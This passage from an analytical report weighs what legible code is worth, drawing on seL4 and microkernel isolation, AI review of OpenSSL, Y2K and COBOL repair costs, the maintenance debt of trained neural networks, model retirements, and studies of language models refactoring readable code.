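One flaw in the top row was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction could give a negative number, which the next instruction treated as an enormous amount of data to copy. In Linux, an attacker could use this to crash or perhaps control the whole machine, but on a microkernel they would control little beyond the driver.

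The 40% of flaws that would disappear is a better guide than the paper's most prominent figure, the 96% that would no longer be critical, because the 96% includes the 38% of all flaws that would still let an attacker read or change data. Even the 40% figure assumes that application programmers take care to distrust the file system and the network, which few now do. Biggs and colleagues judged the flaws from descriptions rather than by attacking a working system, and one of the three judges was a developer of seL4.

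In their results, most of the eliminated flaws disappear because the design confines each driver and service, however badly it is written. Only the 11% depends on the kernel being correct. Isolation therefore reduces the amount of code that anyone has to understand, but it doesn't make the remaining code clearer.

### The price of a small core

Proving code correct takes far more work than reading it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues, who proved that seL4's code meets its specification, put the effort at about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. At 11 person-years for 9,000 lines, a proof for all of Linux would take about 32,000 person-years, and probably more, since larger programs have more interactions to check. Someone also has to revise the proof whenever the code changes, and people still need to read the specification, because a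 proof can't show that the specification describes the right behavior.

The proof also assumes that the hardware works properly. One of the five flaws that a microkernel wouldn't mitigate allowed an attacker to use a phone's touchscreen driver to replace the software that runs before the kernel starts.

Isolation slows programs somewhat, because to read a file, a program has to send a message to another program instead of calling the kernel directly. In the 1980s and 1990s this slowness contributed to the failure of several projects, including a $2 billion one at IBM. Later designs cut a message's round trip to between 500 and 800 processor cycles, well under a millionth of a second. Heiser (2025), in *Why change the kernel ...?*, considers a busy computer that makes 61,000 requests a second and assumes that each needs two round trips of 1,000 cycles. That comes to 122 million cycles a second,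 or about 4% of one 3-gigahertz processor core. This estimate comes from an advocate of microkernels, and a program that makes many more requests would slow down more.

For most organizations, the missing features matter more than the speed. seL4 does not include drivers, file systems or networking, so a company that adopted it would have to write or adapt whatever it needed. Linux already supports a vast range of devices.

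WireGuard, which creates encrypted tunnels between computers, shows how much shorter a program can be when its designer gives up features. Jason Donenfeld wrote the original Linux version in about 4,000 lines. OpenVPN, an older program that does the same job, has more than 100,000 and also relies on a library such as OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues list OpenVPN among the programs Heartbleed affected. WireGuard is so short partly because it offers no choice of encryption methods. If somebody breaks one of its methods, every user has to install a new version, whereas an OpenVPN user might only have to change a setting. WireGuard on Linux also runs inside the kernel, so a mistake in its code could do more damage than the same mistake in an ordinary program.

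### AI review of old code

AI models can now read code that people have neglected. In January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for 12 security flaws, and the security company AISLE reported that its AI system had found all of them. Some had remained in the code for more than 20 years despite the cleanup after Heartbleed, two outside audits and years of fuzzing.

AI review weakens the case for legibility as a way of finding flaws. Suppose a library has 40 hidden flaws, and human reviewers would find 20 of them if the code were clear. If AI review finds 30, including 15 of those 20, clear code lets reviewers find only five more. A company with a limited budget should probably pay for the AI review first.

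Someone then has to decide whether each report is right and repair the flaw without breaking anything else. That takes an understanding of the code, which OpenSSL was short of in 2014. It had almost 1,500 unanswered reports and requests at the time of Heartbleed, and more reports from a machine would not have helped much. Hasty repairs can also be worse than the original problem. In 2006 a Debian developer removed some puzzling lines from OpenSSL to silence an automatic checker's warnings. Those lines supplied most of the randomness for its encryption keys, and for almost two years Debian computers produced keys that attackers could guess. Walden notes that people have partly blamed the complexity of OpenSSL's code for that mistake. AI models can write repairs too, but in a library this important someone still has to judge whether a repair is safe.

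Attackers can use the same models. If the cost of finding a flaw in an obscure program falls from $50,000 to $500, the program becomes worth attacking even if a break-in earns only a few thousand dollars. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published repair. Durumeric and colleagues detected the first attempts to exploit Heartbleed less than 24 hours after its disclosure, and 3% of popular encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. Cheaper discovery therefore helps projects whose maintainers can make and distribute a safe repair within days, but it puts neglected projects at greater risk.

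Automatic review also depends on who controls it. Google's fuzzing service was already testing xz while Jia Tan prepared the backdoor, and in March 2023 Jia Tan changed the service's settings to receive its bug reports. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could easily produce the kind of routine contributions that earned Jia Tan Collin's trust.

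## What it costs when nobody understands an old system: COBOL and the year 2000 problem

When OpenSSL needed help in 2014, a few people still understood its code. Some older business systems remain in use after everyone who understood them has gone. Their owners discover what knowledge they have lost only when something has to change.

### Naur on what programmers know

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is the knowledge in programmers' heads, rather than code or documents. He calls this knowledge a theory, in the sense used by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a billing program can say which part of the business each piece of code deals with, and why the code works that way. They can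 also see when a new request resembles something the program already does, which tells them where the change belongs. Naur thinks rules can't capture that sense of resemblance, just as they can't capture how people recognize a face.

On this account, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, but its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

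Naur's main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. They had the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original team. In several major cases they still overlooked features that the documents discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. The original team saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

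The documents weren't enough on their own, but the second group built a working compiler with both documents and advice. In Naur's other case, the experts who diagnosed faults in a 200,000-line factory monitoring system relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. So the written code mattered even to people who already had the theory.

The longer invoice function from the start of the report preserves one piece of theory, that clause 7 forbids charging for part of a month. Suppose the company now lets customers pay in four instalments. Does each instalment get its own 14-day grace period? Someone who helped design the module may remember that the grace period exists because large customers pay their bills only every two weeks, so each instalment needs one. A comment could have recorded that, but only if its author had foreseen the question. Legible code can preserve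 what a program does and the reasons somebody thought to write down, but on Naur's view it can't preserve the ability to answer unexpected questions.

Naur's conclusion that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible" seems too strong as a practical guide. The six programmers in Sjøberg's study changed web systems that other companies had written, although systems of that kind were familiar and the largest had only about 30,000 lines. Naur himself expects new teams to know something of the old theory nearly always. His more useful warning is that a rebuilt theory is costly and will probably differ from the original, so it may not fit the code.

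### How a two-digit year fails

The year 2000 problem forced thousands of organizations to revisit such programs at the same time. Many programs stored 1985 as 85. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* traces this to the high cost of computer memory in the 1950s and 1960s, and adds that programmers expected owners to replace the systems in time. This invented Python version compares dates written as year, month and day:

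```python
def is_overdue(due_date, today):
    return today > due_date

is_overdue("991215", "991231")   # True
is_overdue("991215", "000110")   # False, but the invoice is 26 days late
```

Subtracting two-digit years also fails. Kappelman (1999), in *Year 2000*, gives the example of a person born in 1957, whose age in 2000 a program would calculate as 0 − 57, or −57, instead of 43. Zarowin (1997), in *The Millenium Muddle*, reports that computers at banks and insurers had already begun making errors in the early 1970s, when they had to handle dates before and after the end of the century.

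The two-digit year was an unusual technical debt because it had to be fixed by a set date, even in programs that nobody had touched for years. Fowler's point that bad code costs nothing until somebody has to work on it therefore doesn't hold here.

### Why finding the dates was the hard part

Repairing one date comparison is easy. A programmer can store four-digit years, or use a method called windowing, which keeps two-digit years and adds a rule that those below 30 belong to the 2000s. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide for US government agencies, opens with a consultant's remark that the project was difficult because of its size and scope, not because of the solution.

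Programmers first had to find every place where a program used a date. A search for "year" finds a variable called `birth_year`, but not a line such as `k = int(x[0:2])`, which turns the first two characters of some text into a number. Zarowin reports that most old programs in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, had so little documentation that people had to go through them line by line. A typical application had several million lines. One contributor to *The Year 2000 FAQ* (Sandler, 1998) described systems that had run on "autopilot" for perhaps decades, and whose current owners had no idea how they worked or which other systems they affected.

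Sandler's collection also includes an estimate by the consultancy Gartner for a medium-sized organization with 8,000 programs of 1,500 lines each. Gartner assumed one relevant reference in every 50 lines and a total cost of $3.6 million to $4.8 million, or $15 to $20 per reference, though many of the edits would have taken seconds.

Testing was necessary because the repairs caused faults. Kappelman reproduces estimates that programmers would remove 95% of the date errors but only 70% of the new errors they introduced while doing so. On those figures, two thirds of the remaining errors would come from the repairs.

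Clearer programs would have made this much cheaper. Kappelman says the changes would have been little trouble if programs had commonly used standard components for dates. A company whose programs all called one `is_overdue` function could have corrected it once, though it would still have had to test the programs and perhaps convert its stored data. The function above is readable but still wrong, so legibility would have made the repair cheaper without preventing the fault.

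### What people expected to pay

The US government's own estimate kept rising. Relias Media's *"Millennium Bug" can make you sick* gives an early figure of $2.3 billion from federal agencies. By 1997 the government's budget office expected $3.8 billion, according to Zarowin, and by 1999 the likely figure was $6.4 billion, according to Kingsford and Dunn (1999), in *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem*. Outside forecasts varied far more:

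| Whose costs | Forecaster | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| World | J. P. Morgan | 200 |
| World | Gartner | 300–600 |
| World | Society for Information Management | 408–616 or more |
| World | Software Productivity Research | 1,335, plus 300 for lawsuits |
| US government | Society for Information Management | 10.3 |
| US government | Gartner | 30 |

The J. P. Morgan figure comes from Zarowin and the others from Kappelman. All of them are forecasts, not records of spending. The Society for Information Management's figures, for example, are extrapolated from a survey in which American firms estimated the work at an average of 38% of one year's computing budget. The forecasts differ too much to show what share of the cost came from code that nobody understood.

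Few serious failures followed in January 2000, and people still disagree about why. Supporters of the repairs say they worked. Critics, including the security researcher Ross Anderson, had said beforehand that the danger was being exaggerated, and they point out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. In a 1998 survey cited by Kingsford and Dunn, 82% of small American businesses were at risk and only 23% had acted, though they still had more than a year left. Small firms also tend to buy standard software, so their suppliers could do most of the repairs.

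The date errors were real, and some had already happened. The dispute is about whether companies should have looked for all of them in advance or waited to repair whatever broke. Waiting is reasonable when a printed report might show the wrong year, but reckless when a payroll might stop. A company could check only the dangerous cases if it understood its systems well enough to identify them. Otherwise, it had to check everything or risk a serious failure. Some of the spending may therefore have gone to unnecessary checks that companies made only because they didn't understand their own systems.

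### Did short dates save more than the repair cost?

In the mid-1990s, Kappelman and colleagues defended the two-digit year, and their defence is the best counterexample to the idea that shortcuts always cost more in the end. Dates make up at least 3% of an organization's stored data. A four-digit year lengthens a date from six characters to eight, so using one would have required about 1% more storage, or 10 megabytes in every gigabyte. In 1995 prices, renting one megabyte of disk storage cost about $10,600 a year in 1963, $1,600 in 1972 and $22 in 1983. Over 30 years, they calculated, short dates saved $1.2 million to $2 million per gigabyte. Invested at 10% a year, these savings would have grown to between $16 million and $24 million, compared with repair bills of $10 million to $50 million per organization.

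The lower figures roughly follow from those prices, but only on generous assumptions. If a company kept paying the 1963 price until 1972 and the 1972 price until 1983, it saved about $1.1 million per gigabyte. If its price fell steadily each year, it saved about $525,000. The savings also have to earn a return of 10% above inflation. With a 10% return not adjusted for inflation, applied to the sums companies actually paid at the time, even the first case yields only about $3 million by 1995.

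The larger problem is that most organizations' data grew over the 30 years, so using an average amount overstates what they saved. More than 80% of the savings come from before 1972, when a gigabyte was an enormous amount of data. Renting storage for that much in 1963 would have cost $10.6 million a year in 1995 prices. If prices fell steadily, a company that stored nothing until 1972 and 1.43 gigabytes from then on would have saved about $71,000. That is 14% of the savings for a company that held one gigabyte throughout, although both averaged one gigabyte over the period.

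Kingsford and Dunn also dispute the comparison with eight characters. A day fits in 8 bits, a month in 8 and a four-digit year in 16, so a full date takes 32 bits, or the space of four characters. Programmers of the time had the skills to pack dates this way, which would have saved storage and avoided the year 2000 problem. Converting packed dates back into readable ones takes some computer time, but Kingsford and Dunn doubt that the delay would have been excessive. Windowing would have needed no extra storage.

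They argue that most programmers used two-digit years out of habit, not to save storage. People had written years that way on paper since at least the 19th century. The veterans they consulted didn't recall any deliberate decision. One developer of a faulty system built in 1997, when storage was cheap, said that two-digit dates "just looked alright". But these few people were recalling events up to three decades old, and others remembered differently. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in 1998 that he had been proud of saving space this way as a programmer. He had never expected the programs to last more than a few years, so he documented them poorly, and he thought he would struggle to follow them now, 30 years after writing them.

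The argument still holds for the early years at a company with a great deal of data. At 10% a year, a dollar saved in 1963 is worth $34 by 2000, so a shortcut can be worthwhile even if removing it costs many times what it saved. But the argument doesn't justify keeping the shortcut. By 1983, short dates saved only $220 a year per gigabyte, and Kappelman himself wrote in 1999 that in most cases they had outlived their usefulness by 20 years or more. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* also treats the original choice as rational and examines why it persisted. It persisted partly because removing it meant understanding old programs, which became harder with every year of undocumented changes.

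### COBOL and unemployment benefits in 2020

The repairs left many COBOL systems in place. People often cite enormous counts of the code still in use, but few explain the counting method. In Sandler's collection, an employee of Satyam, a company that sold programming services, put the total on one type of IBM mainframe at 180 billion lines, maintained by 900,000 programmers, which works out to 200,000 lines per programmer. He gave no method, and his employer stood to gain from a large number. A line count also doesn't measure how much of the code is duplicated, unused or easy to understand.

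COBOL itself is legible, since its instructions use English words, as in `SUBTRACT PAYMENT FROM BALANCE`. Companies no longer understood their COBOL programs because they had changed them for decades without recording why, and because the programmers had left.

In March 2020 the pandemic brought an unprecedented rise in claims for unemployment benefits, which American states pay through their own systems. Congress also created new kinds of benefits, so the states had to change those systems while millions of people were applying. Brookings' *COBOLing together UI benefits* describes long delays and crashes.

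Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared states whose benefit systems used COBOL with states that had more modern systems. Claimants in the COBOL states had more administrative difficulties and waited longer for their money. Total credit and debit card spending there fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to the other states. A blog post, *COBOL and Our Government* (2021), quotes a much larger claim from an earlier draft, that failing to update the COBOL systems reduced US economic output by an extra $181 billion. The draft attributed this to slow processing, delays in filing and people giving up on claiming.

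This is good evidence that bad benefit systems can do great harm, but COBOL is only a marker for an old system. A state that hadn't replaced its software may also have had too few staff, slow computers or an awkward website, and any of these could delay a payment even if the programmers understood every line. Some people who got their benefits late will have spent the money later, so part of the fall in spending was temporary. Measuring the cost of illegibility would require comparing old systems whose staff understood them with ones whose staff didn't.

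### Replacing a system that nobody understands

Naur advises a new team to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which he says would cost no more and might cost less. He gives no figures, and large projects are risky. In 1996 data on software projects reproduced by Kappelman, 3% of projects in the smallest size group were cancelled and 72% finished roughly on time. In the largest group, 24% were cancelled, 55% were more than six months late and only about a fifth finished on time or early. These figures cover software projects in general. Replacing a system that nobody understands may be riskier still, because the old code may be the only record of some rules the new system has to follow.

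A failed replacement also leaves the owner with the old system. Kingsford and Dunn give this as one reason old systems survived. They note that other companies added a modern interface and left the two-digit dates underneath, and they report that some accounting systems had lasted 30 to 40 years.

### Cheap explanations from language models

Language models can now explain COBOL in English and rewrite it in newer languages, which could remove much of the cost of reading it. Gartner's medium-sized organization had 12 million lines to search. At ten tokens a line and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a model could read all of it once for $600, or 20 times for $12,000.

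The faster models make it to understand old code, the weaker the case for maintaining documents and expertise in advance. Suppose a company can keep a system's documents and expertise up to date for 300 hours a year. Without that upkeep, people will need 10,000 hours to work out the system when a major change comes in ten years. At a 10% discount rate, the upkeep is equivalent to about 1,840 hours today and the later work to about 3,860, so the company should do the upkeep. If a model cuts the later work to 2,000 hours, that is equivalent to only about 770 hours today, and the company should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice once models cut the later work by a little more than half. This calculation leaves out the time that good documents save on small changes in the meantime. It also assumes that the company can wait while people work out the system, which the states couldn't do in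 2020.

Translating an old program into a newer language is worth less than explaining it, because engineers can translate it without understanding it. The new program may be easier to read and to hire for, and engineers can test it by running both programs on the same data and checking that the results match. But a perfect translation of `is_overdue` would still fail in January 2000. Kingsford and Dunn recount that something similar happened in the 1960s, when many organizations converted older programs to COBOL and left the two-digit dates in their data files.

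Explanations have a different limit, which is that a model can't recover a reason nobody recorded. It can work out that the terse invoice function drops part of a month, and if it can also read the contract, it may find clause 7. It can't find a reason that somebody mentioned only in a meeting in 1987. It can suggest a plausible one, but a maintainer who believes a wrong reason may do more damage than one who knows the reason is missing. Companies that expect to rely on models should therefore worry less about tidying old code in advance and more about recording decisions, which takes a few minutes each, while the people who made them are still there.

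## Whether trained neural networks are cheaper to maintain than written code

A company with an old program that nobody understands can replace it with a neural network instead of explaining or translating the code. To train the network, the company needs enough examples of right answers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings, called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the examples. Nobody can read the weights the way a maintainer reads a variable name like `amount_due`. If networks are still cheaper to maintain than written code, some software can be cheap to maintain without being legible.

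### Software 2.0

In a 2017 essay, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, gave the name "Software 2.0" to programming with trained neural networks. Boykis (2017) explains in *Data ex machina* that Software 1.0 consists of instructions that a programmer writes. In Software 2.0, people describe the behaviour they want, for example with pairs of inputs and outputs, and a computer searches for a program that fits. According to Full Stack Deep Learning's course notes on a lecture, *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), some people label data, while others maintain ordinary code for displaying it and finding labels that are probably wrong. So people still have to do maintenance, but mostly on a collection of examples.

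Tesla's driving software is the best-known case of neural networks replacing written code. Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, recalls that the team deleted C++ code as its networks improved, including code that combined images from different cameras. Fortune (2024) reports that version 12 replaced the written driving rules with a single network. The car-news site InsideEVs quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 "basically none". Google made a similar change to its translation service. Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, got those figures from someone who had heard them in a talk by Google's Jeff Dean.

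The line counts exaggerate the saving. They leave out the work of collecting and labelling examples, and Clark points out that the new translation system probably relies on Google's supporting infrastructure, which has billions of lines. But many products share that infrastructure, so the translation team may still have far less code of its own to maintain.

*Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017) makes the most direct case that neural networks are easier to maintain, drawing on experience inside Google's parent company. Warden says a single model is far easier to improve than many interconnected modules, and compares the switch to consolidating several debts into one loan with lower payments. Warden sees no real loss in the ability to debug, because nobody fully understands many large systems anyway. That may be true of a program whose last expert has left, but it is a poor reason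 to replace one that its maintainers still understand. A reader of the post also objected that many projects have no examples to learn from until after they go live.

### How a spam filter becomes expensive to change

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argue in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They say these systems have all the problems of ordinary code plus others that come from data.

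A spam filter can illustrate most of these. Suppose it estimates the chance that each message is spam and blocks anything above 50%. It has learned from these invented records of messages from unknown senders:

| Messages from unknown senders | Total | Spam | Share that is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shortened web link | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Without one | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |

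The filter blocks the messages with a shortened link and delivers the others. Then the team removes the link detector because it is slow, and retrains the filter. The only information left for the filter to use is that the sender is unknown, so it gives every message a 78% chance of being spam and blocks all 1,000. These include 180 genuine messages without links, such as questions from new customers. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a written filter, deleting the rule about links would let 760 spam messages through, but it wouldn't block anything new.

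Models that correct other models make improvement harder still. Suppose the filter scores messages to the sales department 30 points too high, so the sales team trains a second model that learns to subtract 30 from the filter's score. Later, the filter's own team fixes the flaw. A spam message that deserves a score of 70 used to get 100 from the filter and 70 from the second model. Now it gets 70 from the filter and 40 from the second model, so sales receives it. The sales department gets more spam until somebody retrains the second model. If teams stack several such corrections, improving any one model can make the whole system worse.

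Data from outside the team causes similar trouble. Suppose another department supplies a reputation score for each sender, and the filter has learned to compensate for an error in those scores. Correcting the error then makes the filter worse. The team can keep a frozen copy of the old scores, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain both versions.

Other people may also use the filter's output without telling its owners. The billing department might read the scores from a log and suspend customers whose messages score above 80. The filter's team doesn't know this, so a routine retraining could change the scores and cause the billing department to suspend the wrong customers.

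The filter also influences its own future training data. It learns from messages that users mark as spam or genuine, but users never see the messages it blocks, so they can't correct it when it blocks a genuine one. Delivering a small random sample of blocked messages would let users correct some of these mistakes, but they would also receive some extra spam.

Finally, someone has to keep track of the settings. If the link detector failed from September 14 to 17, training has to skip the data from those days. The 50% limit is also a setting, and a limit that suited the old model may not suit the retrained one. Sculley and colleagues say that in a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, and that engineers often treat checking the configuration as an afterthought.

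The paper reports engineering experience, not measured costs. It gives no maintenance hours and doesn't compare these systems with written code that does the same job. It acknowledges that technical debt has no strict metric. It also says that companies need machine learning exactly when they can't express the behaviour they want in code alone, so a written alternative may not exist. Some of the problems it describes also affect written code, since any program's output can have users its owners don't know about.

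Warden, who knew an earlier version of the paper, answered that companies increasingly solve the problem by replacing the whole stack with one model. This would remove many of the models that correct each other. But it wouldn't make outside data more reliable or reveal unknown users, and it would put more of the system's behaviour in a component where any change can affect everything.

### Correcting one wrong answer

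Suppose an email filter blocks appointment letters from a hospital. If the filter is written code, a programmer finds the rule that matched, adds an exception, writes a test using one of the letters and reruns the old tests. If the exception names the hospital's address, it affects only mail from that address. A trained filter has no rule to edit. The team has to collect similar letters, label them, retrain the filter and check every other kind of mail, because retraining may have changed how the filter treats any of it.

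Overall accuracy is a poor check for new mistakes. If a new version of a network makes 150 mistakes on 10,000 test messages and the old version made 200, the new one may have fixed 120 old mistakes and made 70 new ones. The team has to compare the two versions message by message to find the 70.

Tesla went through the full process to deal with stop signs partly hidden by leaves. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla's engineers first trained a model to spot such signs. They sent the model to customers' cars with instructions to return similar images, and got tens of thousands. They used these to improve the model and added it to the driving software. CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019) quotes Karpathy saying "you spin this data engine loop over and over".

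Each pass through the loop can take a lot of computing. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch* reports that a full build of the driving software involved 48 networks and 70,000 hours on GPUs, the processors used for training. At an assumed $2 an hour, one build would cost $140,000, and Tesla had to repeat it often. But written rules were hardly an alternative, because nobody knows how to describe every half-hidden sign in code.

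A programmer can easily write a rule that a car must halt completely at a stop sign. In a demonstration of version 12, InsideEVs reports, the car slowed but didn't halt. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop fully. Training data from typical drivers would therefore contain 199 examples of rolling through for every full stop. To make the car stop fully, Tesla would have to find and favour examples from the rare drivers who obey the law.

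One large advantage of retraining is that a single round can correct many kinds of mistake. Suppose writing an exception for one kind of mistake takes four hours, while a round of retraining and checking takes 100 hours, plus one hour per kind of mistake to gather examples. Retraining then takes less work if the team has at least 34 kinds of mistake to correct. If there is only one, retraining takes 101 hours instead of four.

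Google's search engine is a reason to doubt that neural networks are always cheaper to maintain, even at a company with plenty of training examples. Warden listed search ranking among the places where Google had publicly replaced written logic. Eight years later, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), almost every signal that Google used to rank pages was still "hand-crafted", apart from two based on language models. The engineer said that this lets Google know what to fix when something breaks, and that deep learning had made Microsoft's complex ranking systems even harder to fix.

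"Hand-crafted" here includes curves that engineers fit to data, so these signals aren't purely written rules, but engineers can inspect and adjust each one. The notes come from an antitrust case in which Google had an interest in stressing how much skilled work its signals required.

A company can also use a network to find a readable rule and then run only the rule. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for discovering algorithms, found a simple rule for assigning work to the computers in Google's data centres, and that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The company says the advantages of readable code include being easy to debug and predict. Google needs the illegible model only for the search and can maintain the short rule like any other code.

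### Admitted shortcuts in machine-learning projects

Later researchers have measured some of the debt that Sculley and colleagues described. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, counted comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "TODO: make this code simpler". They compared 159 projects of each kind:

| | Language-model projects | Earlier machine-learning projects | Other projects |
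|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit a shortcut | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median life of an admitted shortcut | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Admitted shortcuts later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

An earlier study found twice as many such comments in machine-learning projects as in others. Here the ratio is only 1.27, and the true gap may be smaller, because the comments were found by an automatic classifier that often made mistakes. When the researchers read 377 of the comments it flagged in language-model projects, 44% weren't admissions. Correcting for that would reduce the rate in those projects to about 2.2%. The "other" group would have the same rate if only 32% of its flagged comments were wrong.

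The study counts comments rather than hours, and it covers only the Python code around the models, since weights contain no comments. That code matters because a mature system might be at least 95% code for moving data in and out, according to Sculley and colleagues. Judged by its comments, the Python code is at most slightly worse than ordinary code.

The kinds of shortcut differ more than the totals do. About one in six of the shortcuts the researchers classified in language-model projects involved an outside model or library. One comment reads "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3" (a tokenizer splits text into tokens). The programmers could work around such gaps but had to wait for someone else to fill them.

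### When a supplier withdraws the model

In his 2025 talk, Karpathy added "Software 3.0", in which people program a language model with instructions in English. A spam filter could then be a sentence asking whether a message is spam, plus a few examples. Anyone can read those instructions, but a company usually rents the model that follows them. A rented model stops working when its supplier withdraws it, unlike old COBOL programs, which kept running after everyone who understood them had left.

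In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved software off models withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Among the late changes that two reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% repaired a live system, while 45% were planned and mentioned no fault.

Longer notice seems to help developers make changes on time. They made 89% of the changes late when Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, but only 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Replacing that API required rewriting code rather than just changing a model name, which may also have encouraged developers to plan.

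The edits were usually small. Software that only sent instructions to a model needed a median of six new lines, and software that also searched documents needed 155. Software built on a fine-tuned model, which a company has trained further on its own examples, needed 693, because the extra training doesn't carry over to the replacement model. The figure of 693 comes from only 62 changes.

A six-line edit can still create a lot of work if the new model answers differently. Kim cites an analysis in which some individual answers got worse after such a switch, but the average scores didn't show it. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes on these changes mentioned a test suite for the model's answers, though 11% of the edits added some kind of check. In about 8% of the confirmed changes, the failure had been silent. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because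 its error handling substituted that for the missing answer.

Kim reports that models now last six to twelve months, according to people who track them. If the owner of a spam filter rents a model and spends 40 hours checking each replacement, the checks take 40 to 80 hours a year. A written filter that needs 12 ten-hour changes a year takes 120 hours. The rented model could therefore be cheaper, depending on its fees, but the supplier decides when the work has to be done. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep it as long as it likes, but must still adapt the filter as spammers change their methods.

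### When a network is likely to cost less

A network is most likely to be cheaper when written rules would be long, need constant exceptions and still work badly, as with translation or recognizing half-hidden signs. The company also needs plenty of examples with answers that people can check cheaply, and it must tolerate individual mistakes until the next retraining. A spam filter can meet these conditions, particularly if few other systems depend on its scores. Sculley and colleagues recommend limits on what such a system may do without human attention. The filter could, for example, alert somebody if it blocks far more mail than usual.

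The late-invoice calculation meets none of the conditions. The contract gives an exact rule that fits in a few lines, and a single wrong bill needs correcting at once. A network might wrongly charge a few customers for part of a month, and the company would still need someone who knew about clause 7 to label the examples.

For a car, the comparison also has to include the cost of showing that the software is safe. Barr's team could at least read Toyota's code, whereas investigators of a crash involving an end-to-end network would have no driving rules to read and would depend much more on tests and on records of what the car did.

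The main thing missing from the evidence is a count of the hours people spend on maintenance. Musk and Dean gave line counts, Selvanayagam and colleagues counted comments, and Kim measured the size of edits. A fair comparison would follow a written system and a trained one that do the same job for several years, much as Sjøberg and colleagues compared four versions of one web system. It would count the time people spend on labelling, retraining, checking answers and maintaining the surrounding code, and add the computing bill. Google and Tesla have each run both kinds of system for the same job, so their records might already contain much of the answer.

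## Whether language models also work better in readable code

A company that keeps written code can still have a coding agent maintain it. In the worked example, readable code paid for itself by saving programmers' time, at $100 an hour. An agent's work costs far less, so that saving could almost disappear unless agents make fewer mistakes in clear code or people still have to read it.

### Why models might share people's difficulties

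Language models learned to program from code written by people, who mostly choose names that describe what the code does. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen asked a model to predict the output of a short Java program with a function called `binomialCoefficient`, which counts the ways to choose k items from n. The model identified the formula from the name and answered 3. When the researchers renamed the function `m_001I1` and added useless statements, the model worked through the program line by line, which took more effort but gave the same answer.

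Small models often fail at that slower method. Rong and colleagues asked four of them true-or-false questions about the output of Java programs, and obfuscation (making code harder to read without changing what it does) lowered their accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. Good names can also mislead a model, which may answer from the formula even when the code computes something else.

Long files are a separate problem. An agent works in turns, such as searching, reading a file, editing it and running the tests, and the model processes the whole conversation again at each turn. If the agent opens a 2,000-line file at ten tokens a line, that adds 20,000 tokens to the conversation. Over 30 more turns, the model processes another 600,000 tokens because of that file. Suppliers charge a lower rate for text the model has recently processed.

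On the other hand, agents don't get tired or bored, and they can find every use of a name like `f` in seconds. Tidy code can even make their work harder, because programmers often tidy a long function by splitting it into short ones in different files, which the agent then has to find and open.

### Refactoring 5,000 small programs

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested whether language models break clear code less often. They asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions, half of which had a CodeHealth score of at least 9, the level CodeScene now counts as healthy. They then ran each program's tests and counted a program as broken if any test failed.

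| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, other code | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 (IBM) | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 17%, not significant |
| Claude Code, an agent using Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 27%, not significant |

Three other mid-sized models fell between Granite and Qwen, so healthy code lowered the relative risk of breaking a program by roughly 15% to 30% for all five. The difference was not significant for Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Code, but this is weak evidence that stronger models work equally well in unhealthy code, because the researchers gave these two only 1,000 programs each to save money. Claude Code broke 19 healthy programs and 26 unhealthy ones, which is consistent with anything from a 59% lower risk in healthy code to a 31% higher one.

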